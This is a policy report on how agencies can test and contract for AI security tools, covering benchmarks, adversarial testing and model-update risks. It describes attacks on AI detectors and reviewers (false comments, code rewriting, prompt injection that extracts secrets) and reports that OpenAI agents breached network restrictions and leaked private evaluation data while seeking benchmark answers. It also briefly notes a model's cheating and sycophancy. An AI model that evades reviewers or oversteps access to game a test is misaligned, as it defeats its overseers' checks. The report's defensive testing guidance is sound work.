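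DARPA's announcement puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" was any successful submission, including a verdict on someone else's alert. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. The total works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This figure is too high for a single system, because seven teams worked on the same flaws, and too low for a real project, because it excludes engineers' salaries. An agency budgeting for patches should ask sellers for the cost of each accepted patch, including the cost of failed attempts.

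The rules required all seven finalists to publish their systems as open source. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others followed. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes. According to The Record (2025), the money would go to teams that showed they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects.

The systems were still not easy to use after they were published. They ran on clusters of rented Microsoft servers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas many open-source maintainers have one machine and almost no money. Zhang and colleagues also list things that are missing, such as standard interfaces and an agreed way to get from an AI-reported bug to an accepted patch.

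Neither DARPA's announcement nor the analysis by Zhang and colleagues names an organization that maintains all seven systems. The closest to a common successor is OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech project that is trying to bring the techniques onto one platform and make them easier to deploy. An agency that adopts one of the original systems should expect to maintain it itself, including replacing its language models. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which can retire the versions the systems were built around.

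### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since produced many benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing AI models. *CWE-bench* (2026) cites about a dozen on finding, exploiting or repairing flaws, including *PatchBench* (2026), which covers repair. Two benchmarks with similar names can measure different skills, so a buyer first has to check what each one gives the model and what the model has to produce.

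*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest benchmarks of known flaws, contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In its main task, an agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. A high score means that a model can confirm a reported flaw, which would help a triage team decide which reports to take seriously. The score is weak evidence about false alarms, and about recall, because the agent doesn't have to discover the flaw. Contamination is also possible, because all the flaws have already been repaired and the model may have seen the repairs in training.

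Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) covers both finding and patching. These were some of its scores on November 5, 2026:

| Model | Score | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 80.4% | $3.66 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78.0% | $1.34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | $5.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.3% | $0.13 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.4% | $0.05 |

The top eight models all score between 75% and 81% on CyberBench. The benchmark still has unsolved problems, but for a buyer's purposes it is close to saturation, the point at which the leading models do so well that a benchmark no longer separates them. On a test of 200 problems, a gap of five points could easily be chance. The models differ much more in cost, with Wonder costing about 70 times as much per test as MiMo. An agency choosing between tools built on these models would learn more from the tools' false alarms on its own code than from the ranking.

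Scores are much lower when the security tests are hidden. Endor Labs, a software security company, gives models 200 coding tasks from real projects. One set of tests checks whether the program works, and a hidden set checks whether a historical flaw is gone. Compagna (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 59.8% of the functional tests and 19.0% of the security tests in June 2026. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, reached 87.2% and 37.4%, the best results Endor Labs (2026) had recorded. Fable 5.1 therefore wrote code that worked but failed the security tests on at least about half of the tasks.

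Scores on this benchmark are still far from the maximum, although the security score nearly doubled in three months. Endor Labs sells security products and benefits from evidence that AI-written code is unsafe, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason. Compagna also recorded an unusual amount of cheating by Fable 5. A buyer can infer that a patch-writing agent needs a separate security test, since a working program is weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

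*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) adds further attacks to the testing of patches. After one agent repairs a flaw that has never been public, new attacks test the repair. A patch that stopped the original attack could still fail against a later one. The study used only five software environments, and whether AI was better at attack or at repair depended on the environment, the AI system and the type of weakness. A buyer therefore can't assume that a repair score for one program will hold for another, but can copy the method by having someone attack each patch again in a new way.

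Even private test cases can leak. In July 2026, according to the same paper, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards broke through network restrictions while looking for benchmark solutions. They got into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Later scores on those problems may be contaminated. An agency should keep its reserve of unused flaws on machines that the tools under test cannot reach.

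Benchmark results can also be better than results on real software. Lbath and colleagues concluded that by November 2026, AI agents had found, validated and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human help. There was less evidence for open-weight models, which had checked patches without human help on a benchmark but had reached only a lower level of autonomy on real software. An agency that plans to use an open-weight model should test its ability to check patches separately.

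### Tests of intrusion detectors and triage assistants

The best-known independent tests of intrusion detectors come from the nonprofit MITRE, which has run its ATT&CK Evaluations since 2019. ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalog of attackers' techniques. Testers imitate a known group's attack step by step on machines protected by a product, and record what the product detects or blocks. Sellers take part voluntarily, and MITRE does not rank them.

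The 2025 round of MITRE's evaluations imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, which works for the Chinese state. It was the first to include an attack on cloud servers and the early stage in which attackers explore a network, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025). To reduce alert fatigue, MITRE also gave more weight to accurate alerts that help an analyst act.

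In the previous round, some products had a higher false-positive rate than detection rate, MITRE's William Booth says in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*. Yet several sellers advertised scores of 100% in 2025, as others had before. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had warned after the 2024 round that a seller with a perfect score has probably shown only its favorable results or used settings unrealistic on a working network. A buyer who sees such a claim should ask for the false-positive results from the same test and the settings used.

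Three large sellers stayed out of the 2025 round of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) reports that Microsoft announced its decision on June 13 and that SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed theirs on September 12. All three said they wanted to use their resources elsewhere. *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* (Selvaraj, 2025) mentions the company's internal security program and product development, and SentinelOne (2025) also gives priority to its products. Palo Alto Networks (2025) notes that its product detected 100% of the techniques in the two previous rounds, and a company with a perfect record has little to gain from another test that could end it.

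The number of sellers taking part in MITRE's evaluations had already been falling, from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, then 11 in 2025 (Techzine, 2025). MITRE (2025) has promised more discussion with sellers and users for the 2026 round. A seller's absence does not show that its product is poor, but its older results describe an older version. To assess the current version, a buyer would have to commission its own attack exercise or rely on the seller's figures.

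Even a current MITRE result applies only partly to an agency's network. It shows whether a product can recognize particular techniques under particular settings, but not how many false alarms the agency's own backup jobs, remote workers and old printers will cause. A trial of several weeks on the live network would measure that, provided analysts check the alarms.

Triage assistants are harder to evaluate because the right answer depends on the organization. A login from Brazil at 3 a.m. may be urgent for a county tax office but routine for an embassy. GAO reported in November 2026 that experts have no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's defensive abilities. An agency can make a small test by replaying a month of its old alerts, including any real intrusions, and recording where the assistant ranks the intrusions. Most agencies will have only a few. If a test has three,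 an assistant that misjudges one intrusion in four would still rank them all correctly 42% of the time, so the agency should add simulated attacks before it lets the assistant close any alerts by itself.

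## What tests against an attacker show

Tests with seeded flaws and replayed alerts measure how often a tool errs on material that wasn't designed to fool it. A real intruder may know which product an agency uses, get a copy and practice on it. The agency therefore needs a second test, in which people try to make the tool fail.

Tests against an attacker check for evasion, manipulation and takeover. In evasion, the tool passes malicious material as safe, as when a detector lets a disguised virus through. In manipulation, text in the code or logs being examined influences the model's output. For example, an intruder might add a sentence to a login record saying that the session is an approved test, and a triage assistant might treat it as one. In a takeover, the attacker uses the tool's access rights, such as a patch-writing agent's permission to change code.

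### Evasion

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge program files. They studied how the product scored files and found a small addition that made malicious files look harmless to it without changing what the files did. The addition worked on close to 90% of 384 malicious files, and the project took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance's own tests put the success rate at 50%. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives both figures and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

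Cylance sent customers a fix within three days. The fix added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features dominated a score, and removed the features that were easiest to abuse. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published bypass but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" allowed others. Its assessment recommends keeping signatures and rules alongside the model and adding a separate check elsewhere on the network. Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the assessment, later argued at CISA that AI testing is a subset of software testing.

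Attackers can now use AI to study security products. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company found around a dozen AI agents writing and testing malware against its own product and those of CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The agents read published security research, tested the techniques on virtual machines and reported the results. They produced nearly 80 software modules that tested more than 70 techniques.

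How well the modules worked is uncertain. The agents reported many failures at first and almost universal success after several rounds, but Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* finds that the laboratory's records do not necessarily support this. Sophos sells one of the products under attack, so it has an interest in doubting the claim. Sophos also reports that the same operator later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data, so some were apparently good enough to use. Humans directed and reviewed the work throughout.

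Sophos discovered the laboratory because an unfamiliar machine had registered under a customer's account and raised alerts about files in a test folder. A seller may therefore learn before its customers do that somebody is practicing against its product.

### Manipulation

The comments programmers write to explain their code don't affect how the program runs, but a language model reads them along with the code. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested whether false comments could hide real flaws from four AI detectors. A coding model wrote 125 functions, each containing the same type of memory error. It then added comments claiming the code was safe, and revised them after reading the detector's explanation of its verdict.

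Without the false comments, each detector caught between 105 and 115 of the flaws. Adding the comments made the most resistant detector change its verdict on 91% of the flaws it had caught, and the least resistant on all of them. About ten attempts per flaw hid more than half of the flaws, and 30 attempts hid roughly 90%. In the least resistant system, several AI agents debated each finding, and the agent assigned to defend the code cited the false comments as evidence. Comments that resembled a security analysis worked best, while fake test results were among the least convincing.

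These detectors ran on small or old models, including GPT-4o. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on code reviewers that ran on Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, using 159 published vulnerabilities. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and the vulnerability still worked. Against GPT-5.5, an attack that rewrote the code succeeded 12.5 times as often as the best attack that used only comments or descriptions. The latter therefore succeeded at most 8% of the time, since no success rate can exceed 100%. Against Sonnet 5 the ratio was 2.5, so the limit is 40%. Newer models therefore seem harder to mislead with comments or descriptions alone, although the two experiments used different flaws and rules.

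The code-rewriting attack is a form of evasion in which the attacker uses the reviewer's explanations to rewrite the code. In one case, the reviewer rejected a change to a file-serving package because the change allowed access to files outside a permitted folder. The attacker fixed the check that the reviewer had criticized and won approval, but the code still exposed files outside the folder by another route.

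Withholding explanations for rejected patches would hinder attackers, but also honest programmers. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents successfully revised 21% of rejected patches when given an explanation and 8% when given only the verdict. An agency could reasonably give full explanations to its own staff and less detail to contributors it doesn't know.

### Takeover

The clearest public case of attackers turning an organization's AI tools against it involves Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $6.3 billion on October 29, 2026. The tools were internal, and nobody has described them as security products, but security tools often have similarly broad access.

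EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) summarizes Binance's preliminary report. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to download a coding assignment to a work computer, whose security software missed the malicious code in it. On October 20, the attackers used this computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its currency. On one device they found a digital token that let its holder deploy software.

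Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). The FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that only the use of the victim's own AI was new. He calls the other steps, including an overly broad deployment permission, classic methods. EconoTimes does not report what the AI tools were allowed to do, so it is unclear whether tighter limits would have prevented the theft. But attackers who controlled one engineer's computer used the tools to reach two more, which is a good reason to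 include an AI tool's permissions in any security review. Binance has since rebuilt the tools and plans to invite outside experts to review the incident.

A tool can also leak the passwords and keys it holds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defenses against an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. The one defense that held, ordinary software that checked each answer before delivering it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

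### Why known attacks make a weak test

If nobody were trying to cause failures, 15,000 trials without one would put the failure rate below about 0.02%. That calculation assumes future cases resemble the test cases, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of malicious files. An attacker who sends one file without testing it first has a 1% chance of success. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can make 500 variants of the file, test them and send one that passes.

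| Detector's miss rate | Chance that at least one of 50 variants passes | Chance that at least one of 500 variants passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |

The variant that passes will probably get through at every agency running the same version of the detector, so the 99% detection rate offers no protection against it. These figures hold only if each variant is an independent attempt. Variants of one file resemble each other, which lowers the attacker's chances, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who changes the file at random.

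A fixed set of attacks can't measure this risk, and it becomes less useful once the seller knows which attacks it contains. If an agency always tests with the same 200 malicious files and the seller trains its product to recognize them, the product will score 100% even if it is no better at stopping other malicious files.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and their colleagues tested 12 published defenses for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap on one small model, where defenses that did well on standard tests let through up to 50% of tailored attacks. Neither experiment tested finished security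 products, which may have other protection. Still, a seller's claim that its tool blocks 99% of a standard set of attacks is little evidence of how well it would stop a determined attacker.

An unsuccessful attack can be weak evidence too. *RAISED* (2026) presents a newer defense and tests it against a program that tailors attacks to its target. The program got no signal it could use to improve its attacks, so the paper claims only that the defense resists fixed attacks. A buyer who hears that testers failed to break a tool should ask how long they tried and whether the same methods have ever broken a similar product.

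### Terms for the contract and the test plan

Least privilege means giving a tool only the access its task requires. A code scanner needs to read code but not change it. A patch-writing agent can work on a separate copy and leave the final merge to a programmer, and a triage assistant rarely needs an administrator's password. The contract should list every permission, and the agency can test the list by giving its testers control of the tool's account and seeing what they can reach. This test stays useful as attacks change because it assumes that one has already succeeded.

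Researchers have less evidence about software that enforces such limits by checking each action an AI agent tries to take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether these checks withstand a strong attacker who knows the rules. Its proposed test also measures how much useful work the agent can still do and how often it asks a person for approval. An agency should record both, because an analyst who approves 50 requests a day may well approve a malicious one.

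The contract should also require the seller to separate the model's instructions from untrusted input, meaning anything an outsider could have written. Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared several ways of doing this for code comments. Telling the detectors to distrust comments helped little and sometimes made the attack more successful. Adding a separate first step that analyzed the code without its comments helped substantially where the detector's design allowed it. A separate model that deleted any comment it could not verify from the code gave all four detectors the best protection.

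Deleting every comment would be simpler, but honest comments help detectors find flaws. An agency should therefore repeat its usual tests of recall and false alarms with the filter switched on. It can also ask for ordinary software that checks the tool's answers, as in the experiment with 15,000 attacks. Such software can detect a password it has on file, but it can't verify a scanner's judgment that a function is safe.

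For adversarial tests, the agency should specify the testers' resources instead of a list of attacks. It might give two testers ten working days, their own copy of the tool, the explanations that users see, and up to 500 attempts at each goal. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how testers can save effort by starting with existing attacks and moving to tailored ones only when the defense stops the simpler ones. Old attacks are worth keeping for regression tests, because they show whether an update has reintroduced a vulnerability that the seller had fixed.

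The agency should test again whenever the model, prompts, filters or permissions change, and whenever somebody publishes a bypass of a similar product. DoD tells its organizations to use its AI security guidance when they update a system, where feasible, and in their annual reviews of security controls. An annual review alone would be too slow to catch a bypass that took two people a week to develop.

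Reporting terms have to mention bypasses explicitly. The researchers who defeated Cylance's product told SearchSecurity that they didn't warn the company before publishing because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". The bypass has no CVE number, the identifier that security teams normally use to track a published flaw. A seller that had promised to report "vulnerabilities" could argue that it owed its customers no notice. GSA's 72-hour rule may not help either, since it covers material violations of the clause, and a scanner error caused by a false comment may not be one.

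The contract could define a bypass as any repeatable way to make the tool pass material it should report, or act outside its permissions. The seller would have to report any bypass within 72 hours of learning about it, whoever found it, along with any signs that attackers were practicing against the product. The report would state which versions are affected and what customers can do until a repair is ready. The agency could then turn on its fallback and recheck the files, code and alerts the tool already passed.

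## What happens when the model is updated

A test result describes the tool as it was when tested. If the seller or one of its suppliers later changes something, the agency has to decide how much of its evidence still applies. It can do that only if it learns of the change, and suppliers announce some changes far more reliably than others.

### What the buyer can see

| Change | What the buyer sees | Example |
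|---|---|---|
| Serving or configuration change | Usually nothing, because the product and model keep their names | The supplier sends requests to different servers, or the seller edits a prompt |
| Minor version | A small step in the version number, if the seller discloses its base model | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 |
| Major version | A new generation, usually with publicity | Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 |
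| Retirement | A date after which the old model stops answering | Anthropic switches off Sonnet 4.5 |

Suppliers choose version numbers, so they are only a rough guide to how much a model has changed. Despite the small change in number, Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug that Opus 4.6 missed. Anthropic also found the new model wordier and began adjusting Claude Code for it a few weeks before the release. This work produced the instruction to keep answers short, which reached users on the same day as the new model. A buyer who noticed a decline that week would naturally have blamed the model, but the instruction made Opus 4.6 worse too.

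Conventional software is easier to identify than a hosted model. A security bulletin names the affected version, and anyone can check a copy by computing its hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does. A hosted model's name only determines where the supplier's computers send a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what can change while the name stays the same, including the model itself, its system prompts, the filters against misuse, the hardware and the serving software. They call a claim about a model "unbound" if nobody can later establish which configuration it describes. "Passed the acceptance test in March" is unbound if the agency recorded only the model's name. Two customers can also get different configurations under one name on the same day, for example during a gradual rollout, so one agency's test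 may not apply to another's tool.

### How often hosted models change

In 2023, Chen and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, had changed substantially over several months. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes shifts in the models' accuracy, formatting and safety behavior. Even a change in format can stop a security tool from working, because the software that reads the model's output may not recognize a correct finding in an unfamiliar layout.

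More recent measurements cover services that promise a fixed version. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to its answers, to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough for their purposes, not even the dated snapshots that customers choose to keep a version fixed. A dated name is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, although a new code doesn't prove that the answers changed, since a different server setup may give the same results.

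Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked at the models' output instead. A language model calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, and some suppliers let customers see the highest probabilities. The researchers sent each model the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first word or fragment of its reply. These vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages from two periods. It then repeatedly shuffles the results at random between the two periods to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

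In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking it 100 algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, so at least 152 services showed none. The rate varied by provider, from 2.2 changes per service per year at Fireworks to 0.8 at Chutes.

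*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. Other methods may need the probabilities behind that text, which only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway reveal. The new method searches for inputs to which the model is about equally likely to give either of two replies, because even a tiny change to the model will noticeably alter how often it gives each one. The researchers tried this on 131 services.

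Neither method can show whether a scanner has become better or worse at finding flaws. An agency usually can't send the letter "x" straight to the model inside a seller's product, but the seller can. The contract could therefore require the seller to run such a monitor and report every alarm. The agency would then repeat its own tests.

The agency can also monitor the finished tool. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that operators take between a day and several weeks to notice a supplier's unannounced update. Counting error messages doesn't help, because the altered model still answers every request. The paper recommends tracking measures such as the length of answers and their similarity to earlier ones. For a scanner, an agency could track the number of findings per thousand functions and the share that programmers reject. If a scanner's findings in C code drop from the usual 20 a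 week to 6, the agency should find out why.

### Faults behind an unchanged name

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made several Claude models worse while their names stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail.

On August 5, Anthropic's software began sending 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

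A second fault, which began on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. The third arose when new code, meant to improve how the models choose words, exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. The models then sometimes failed to consider the most probable word, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

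The effect depended on where customers bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. An agency should therefore record both the base model's name and the company that hosts it, and treat a change of host as a change to the tool.

An acceptance test could easily have missed the misrouting. Suppose an agency had tested a scanner that August on 300 seeded flaws, with one request per flaw. At the initial rate, two or three requests would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to affect the score noticeably. In the worst hour, about 48 would have. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same wrong server, so a scanner that works through a program in one long session might do one scan badly and the next one well. Testers can reduce this risk by spreading their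 runs over several days and sessions.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, and the company opened its investigation late that month. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted the public notice about the misrouting on September 9, five weeks after the fault began and five days after Anthropic deployed the main fix. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12. An agency that had read the first notice and decided it was unaffected would have had to check again.

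A deliberate update can cause similar trouble. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, users could not tell which version they had, because both were called GPT-4o. A triage assistant with this defect might agree with a tired analyst who wrongly judged an alarm harmless.

### Testing both models on the same flaws

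When the agency does learn of a new model, it should run the old and new versions on the same seeded flaws and compare the results flaw by flaw. Suppose a scanner found 240 of 300 flaws with its old base model and finds 246 with the new one. Its recall has risen from 80% to 82%, but the two models did not find the same flaws:

| | New model finds it | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model found it | 222 | 18 |
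| Old model missed it | 24 | 36 |

Only the 42 flaws on which the models disagree help show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of these flaws would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 18 would then occur about 44% of the time (exact *p* ≈ 0.44), so the improvement could easily be chance. With 42 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 28 to 14 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

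This result doesn't prove that the models are equally good either, because the true change in recall could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. Even if overall recall hasn't fallen, the scanner no longer reports 18 flaws that the old model reported, or 7.5% of the old model's total.

Some of these losses may just be variation between runs. The agency should run each model five more times on the 18 flaws and count only the new runs, because the original runs were used to select those flaws. If the new model had a 60% chance of finding a flaw in each run, it would miss that flaw all five times only about 1% of the time. If the old model finds a flaw in all five new runs and the new model finds it in none, the agency can treat the loss as real.

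The agency should then sort the real losses by type and severity. Suppose there are 11, and 8 are memory errors in C code. A department that writes only web applications could accept the new model. A department that runs border-control software written in C would lose part of what it paid for, so it should hold back the update, at least for that software.

The seller may be able to recover the lost detections by changing a prompt or repairing a filter that no longer suits the model's answers. The agency should give the seller new examples of the same kinds of flaw and keep the original 18 secret. After the repair, the agency has to repeat the full test, because a prompt that recovers eight memory errors may make the tool miss ten web flaws it used to find.

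If the repair fails, the agency can add a rule-based scanner for the type of flaw the new model misses, keep using the old model for C code while it remains available, or have people review the riskiest files. It should also scan all its current code with the old model before losing access to it, and save the findings. This will catch some flaws that the new model would overlook, but it won't help with code written later.

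If an updated intrusion detector misses an attack that the old version blocked, that attack may get through as soon as the agency switches. The agency therefore needs a rule or other fallback in place for each serious lost detection before it switches.

The agency should also repeat its false-alarm test to check that the 24 gains don't come from the new model reporting more of everything. It can then add the flaws on which the models differed to its permanent regression test. The contract could let the agency refuse a new model that misses more than, say, three dangerous flaws that the old one found reliably.

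### Notice and overlap under the GSA AI clause

A paired test is possible only while both models are running. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, summarizes what the October text of the GSA AI clause requires:

| Event | Contractor's duty | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Major version | Reasonable efforts to provide the successor and its documentation while the old model still runs | At least 30 calendar days |
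| Minor version | The same | At least 15 calendar days |
| Material change that makes the model worse | Notice of the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found | Within 7 calendar days of identifying it |
| Retirement by another company | Notice to the agency, and best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available | Notice within 5 business days of hearing from that company; no minimum overlap |

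Many security tools run on rented models, so their buyers will often depend on the weakest protection, in the last row. Even the 30-day overlap requires only reasonable efforts. An order should also define "major" and "minor", since otherwise a supplier could halve the time for testing by its choice of version number. The simplest definition would treat every replacement of the base model as major.

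With the seven-day notice, an agency learns of harm after it has begun. If a seller had identified the Sonnet 4 misrouting from the public notice on September 9, 2025, it could have waited until September 16 to tell the agency, six weeks after the fault started. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had argued that contractors often learn of a supplier's changes only if the supplier publishes release notes. That is fair, but because the duty to notify begins when the seller identifies a problem, it also favors a seller that never checks for one. An order could require the seller to run a short regression test every week and treat a failed test as identification.

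According to Zava, the October text allows the government to run its own automated benchmarks on the system as users receive it, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to supply the tools. An agency can therefore test a successor model inside the finished scanner, with the seller's new prompts and filters, and not just as a bare model.

A recent retirement shows how little time these terms may leave the seller. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. A scanner's seller could have waited until October 7 to tell the agency. But to give the agency the clause's 30 days with both versions, the seller would have needed a working scanner with the new model by October 31. That would have left it a month from Anthropic's notice to choose a model, rewrite its prompts and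 do its own testing.

Zava also points out that OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which developers use to test models, to shut down on the same day in November. A team that relied on the service would have had to rebuild its tests while replacing its model. An agency can avoid this by keeping its test cases, scoring rules and old results on its own machines, in a format that doesn't depend on any supplier.

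### Re-verification in 30 days

The schedule below starts when the agency receives a working version of the product with the new model. By then, the agency needs to have prepared its test set and chosen the people who will check the results.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Record the version, settings and host; check the tool's permissions and where it sends data; try ten easy cases |
| 3–7 | Run both versions five times on the seeded flaws, and on 10,000 of the agency's own functions |
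| 3–16 | Two testers attack the new version |
| 8–14 | Programmers check the new findings; examiners repeat the lost detections |
| 8–23 | Both versions examine live code or traffic, and staff compare the results |
| 15–23 | The seller repairs serious losses; the agency repeats the seeded test |
| 24–26 | Officials accept the new version, accept it with a fallback, or refuse it |
| 27–30 | The agency switches in stages while the old version is still available |

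The 30 calendar days between October 31 and November 30, 2026 included only 18 working days for federal staff, because of weekends, Veterans Day and Thanksgiving. The attack exercise alone takes ten working days, so it has to overlap with the other tests. The agency also has to decide in advance what it will do if the new version fails on day 24, because by then it may be too late to find another product, and the old model will become unavailable a week later whatever officials decide.

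A 15-day overlap for a minor version leaves about 11 working days, in which an agency could test the new version on the seeded flaws and its collection of old attacks, run the false-alarm test and check the tool's permissions. If the tool only makes suggestions, the agency could postpone the full attack exercise until after the switch. A detector that can cut connections should run in alarm-only mode until that exercise is complete.

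### The case for fast updates

GSA's June draft would have required 30 days' written notice before any planned material change, including a new model or supplier. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) objects that suppliers update cloud and AI services continuously and can't write to every contracting officer each time. In BSA's view, the rule would force companies to maintain a separate product for the government. That product would probably cost more and might well lag behind the commercial one.

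BSA's stronger argument is that a compulsory 30-day wait would leave government systems exposed to vulnerabilities that suppliers had already discovered. Cylance released a fix three days after researchers published a way to bypass its antivirus product, and waiting another 27 days would only have given attackers more time to use it. Agencies also lose out when ordinary improvements are delayed. In Endor Labs' tests of AI-written code, the security score of Anthropic's Fable models nearly doubled between June and September 2026.

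BSA asks GSA to exempt emergency patches and accept prompt notice afterwards, which is reasonable. It also wants to limit "material change" to changes that harm security, data handling or functions that customers rely on, which would exclude performance improvements and routine configuration changes. But a seller can't know that a change is harmless until it has tested it, and several of the faults at Anthropic began as the kind of change BSA would exclude. The company was trying to improve word selection in August 2025 and to shorten waiting times in March 2026, and it described the August 29 change as routine.

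A contract can treat emergency repairs and planned changes differently. The seller could install an emergency repair immediately, tell the agency within 24 hours and keep the previous version ready. The agency would then run a short regression test within two working days. For planned changes to the model or prompts, the agency would get the full overlap. BSA proposes that release notes serve as notice for small changes. That could work if the notes name every change to the model and prompts and the seller sends them to the agency's testers.

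### Ways to control the timing

An agency can pin a model's version, which means asking for one named version and staying with it. It can also run two versions in parallel, host a model itself or introduce an update in stages.

| Method | Cost | Security | Lost capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Low | Old weaknesses remain; attackers can practice on a fixed target | Grows until the agency updates |
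| Parallel running | Two sets of model fees and extra staff time | Two systems hold the agency's data | Little |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Hardware and specialist staff | Data stays inside; the agency must patch the serving software | Possibly large, if the best models are not open |
| Staged rollout | Low to moderate | A bad update reaches fewer systems at first | Short delay for most users |

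Pinning is a sensible default for a code scanner because it prevents planned replacements from arriving without warning. The findings on dated snapshots indicate that it can't prevent every change. A pinned model still runs on the supplier's servers, so the misrouting in 2025 would have affected customers who had pinned a version of Sonnet 4. Pinning ends when the supplier retires the model, and an agency that stays on one version for 14 months may then face a much larger change than one that updates every quarter.

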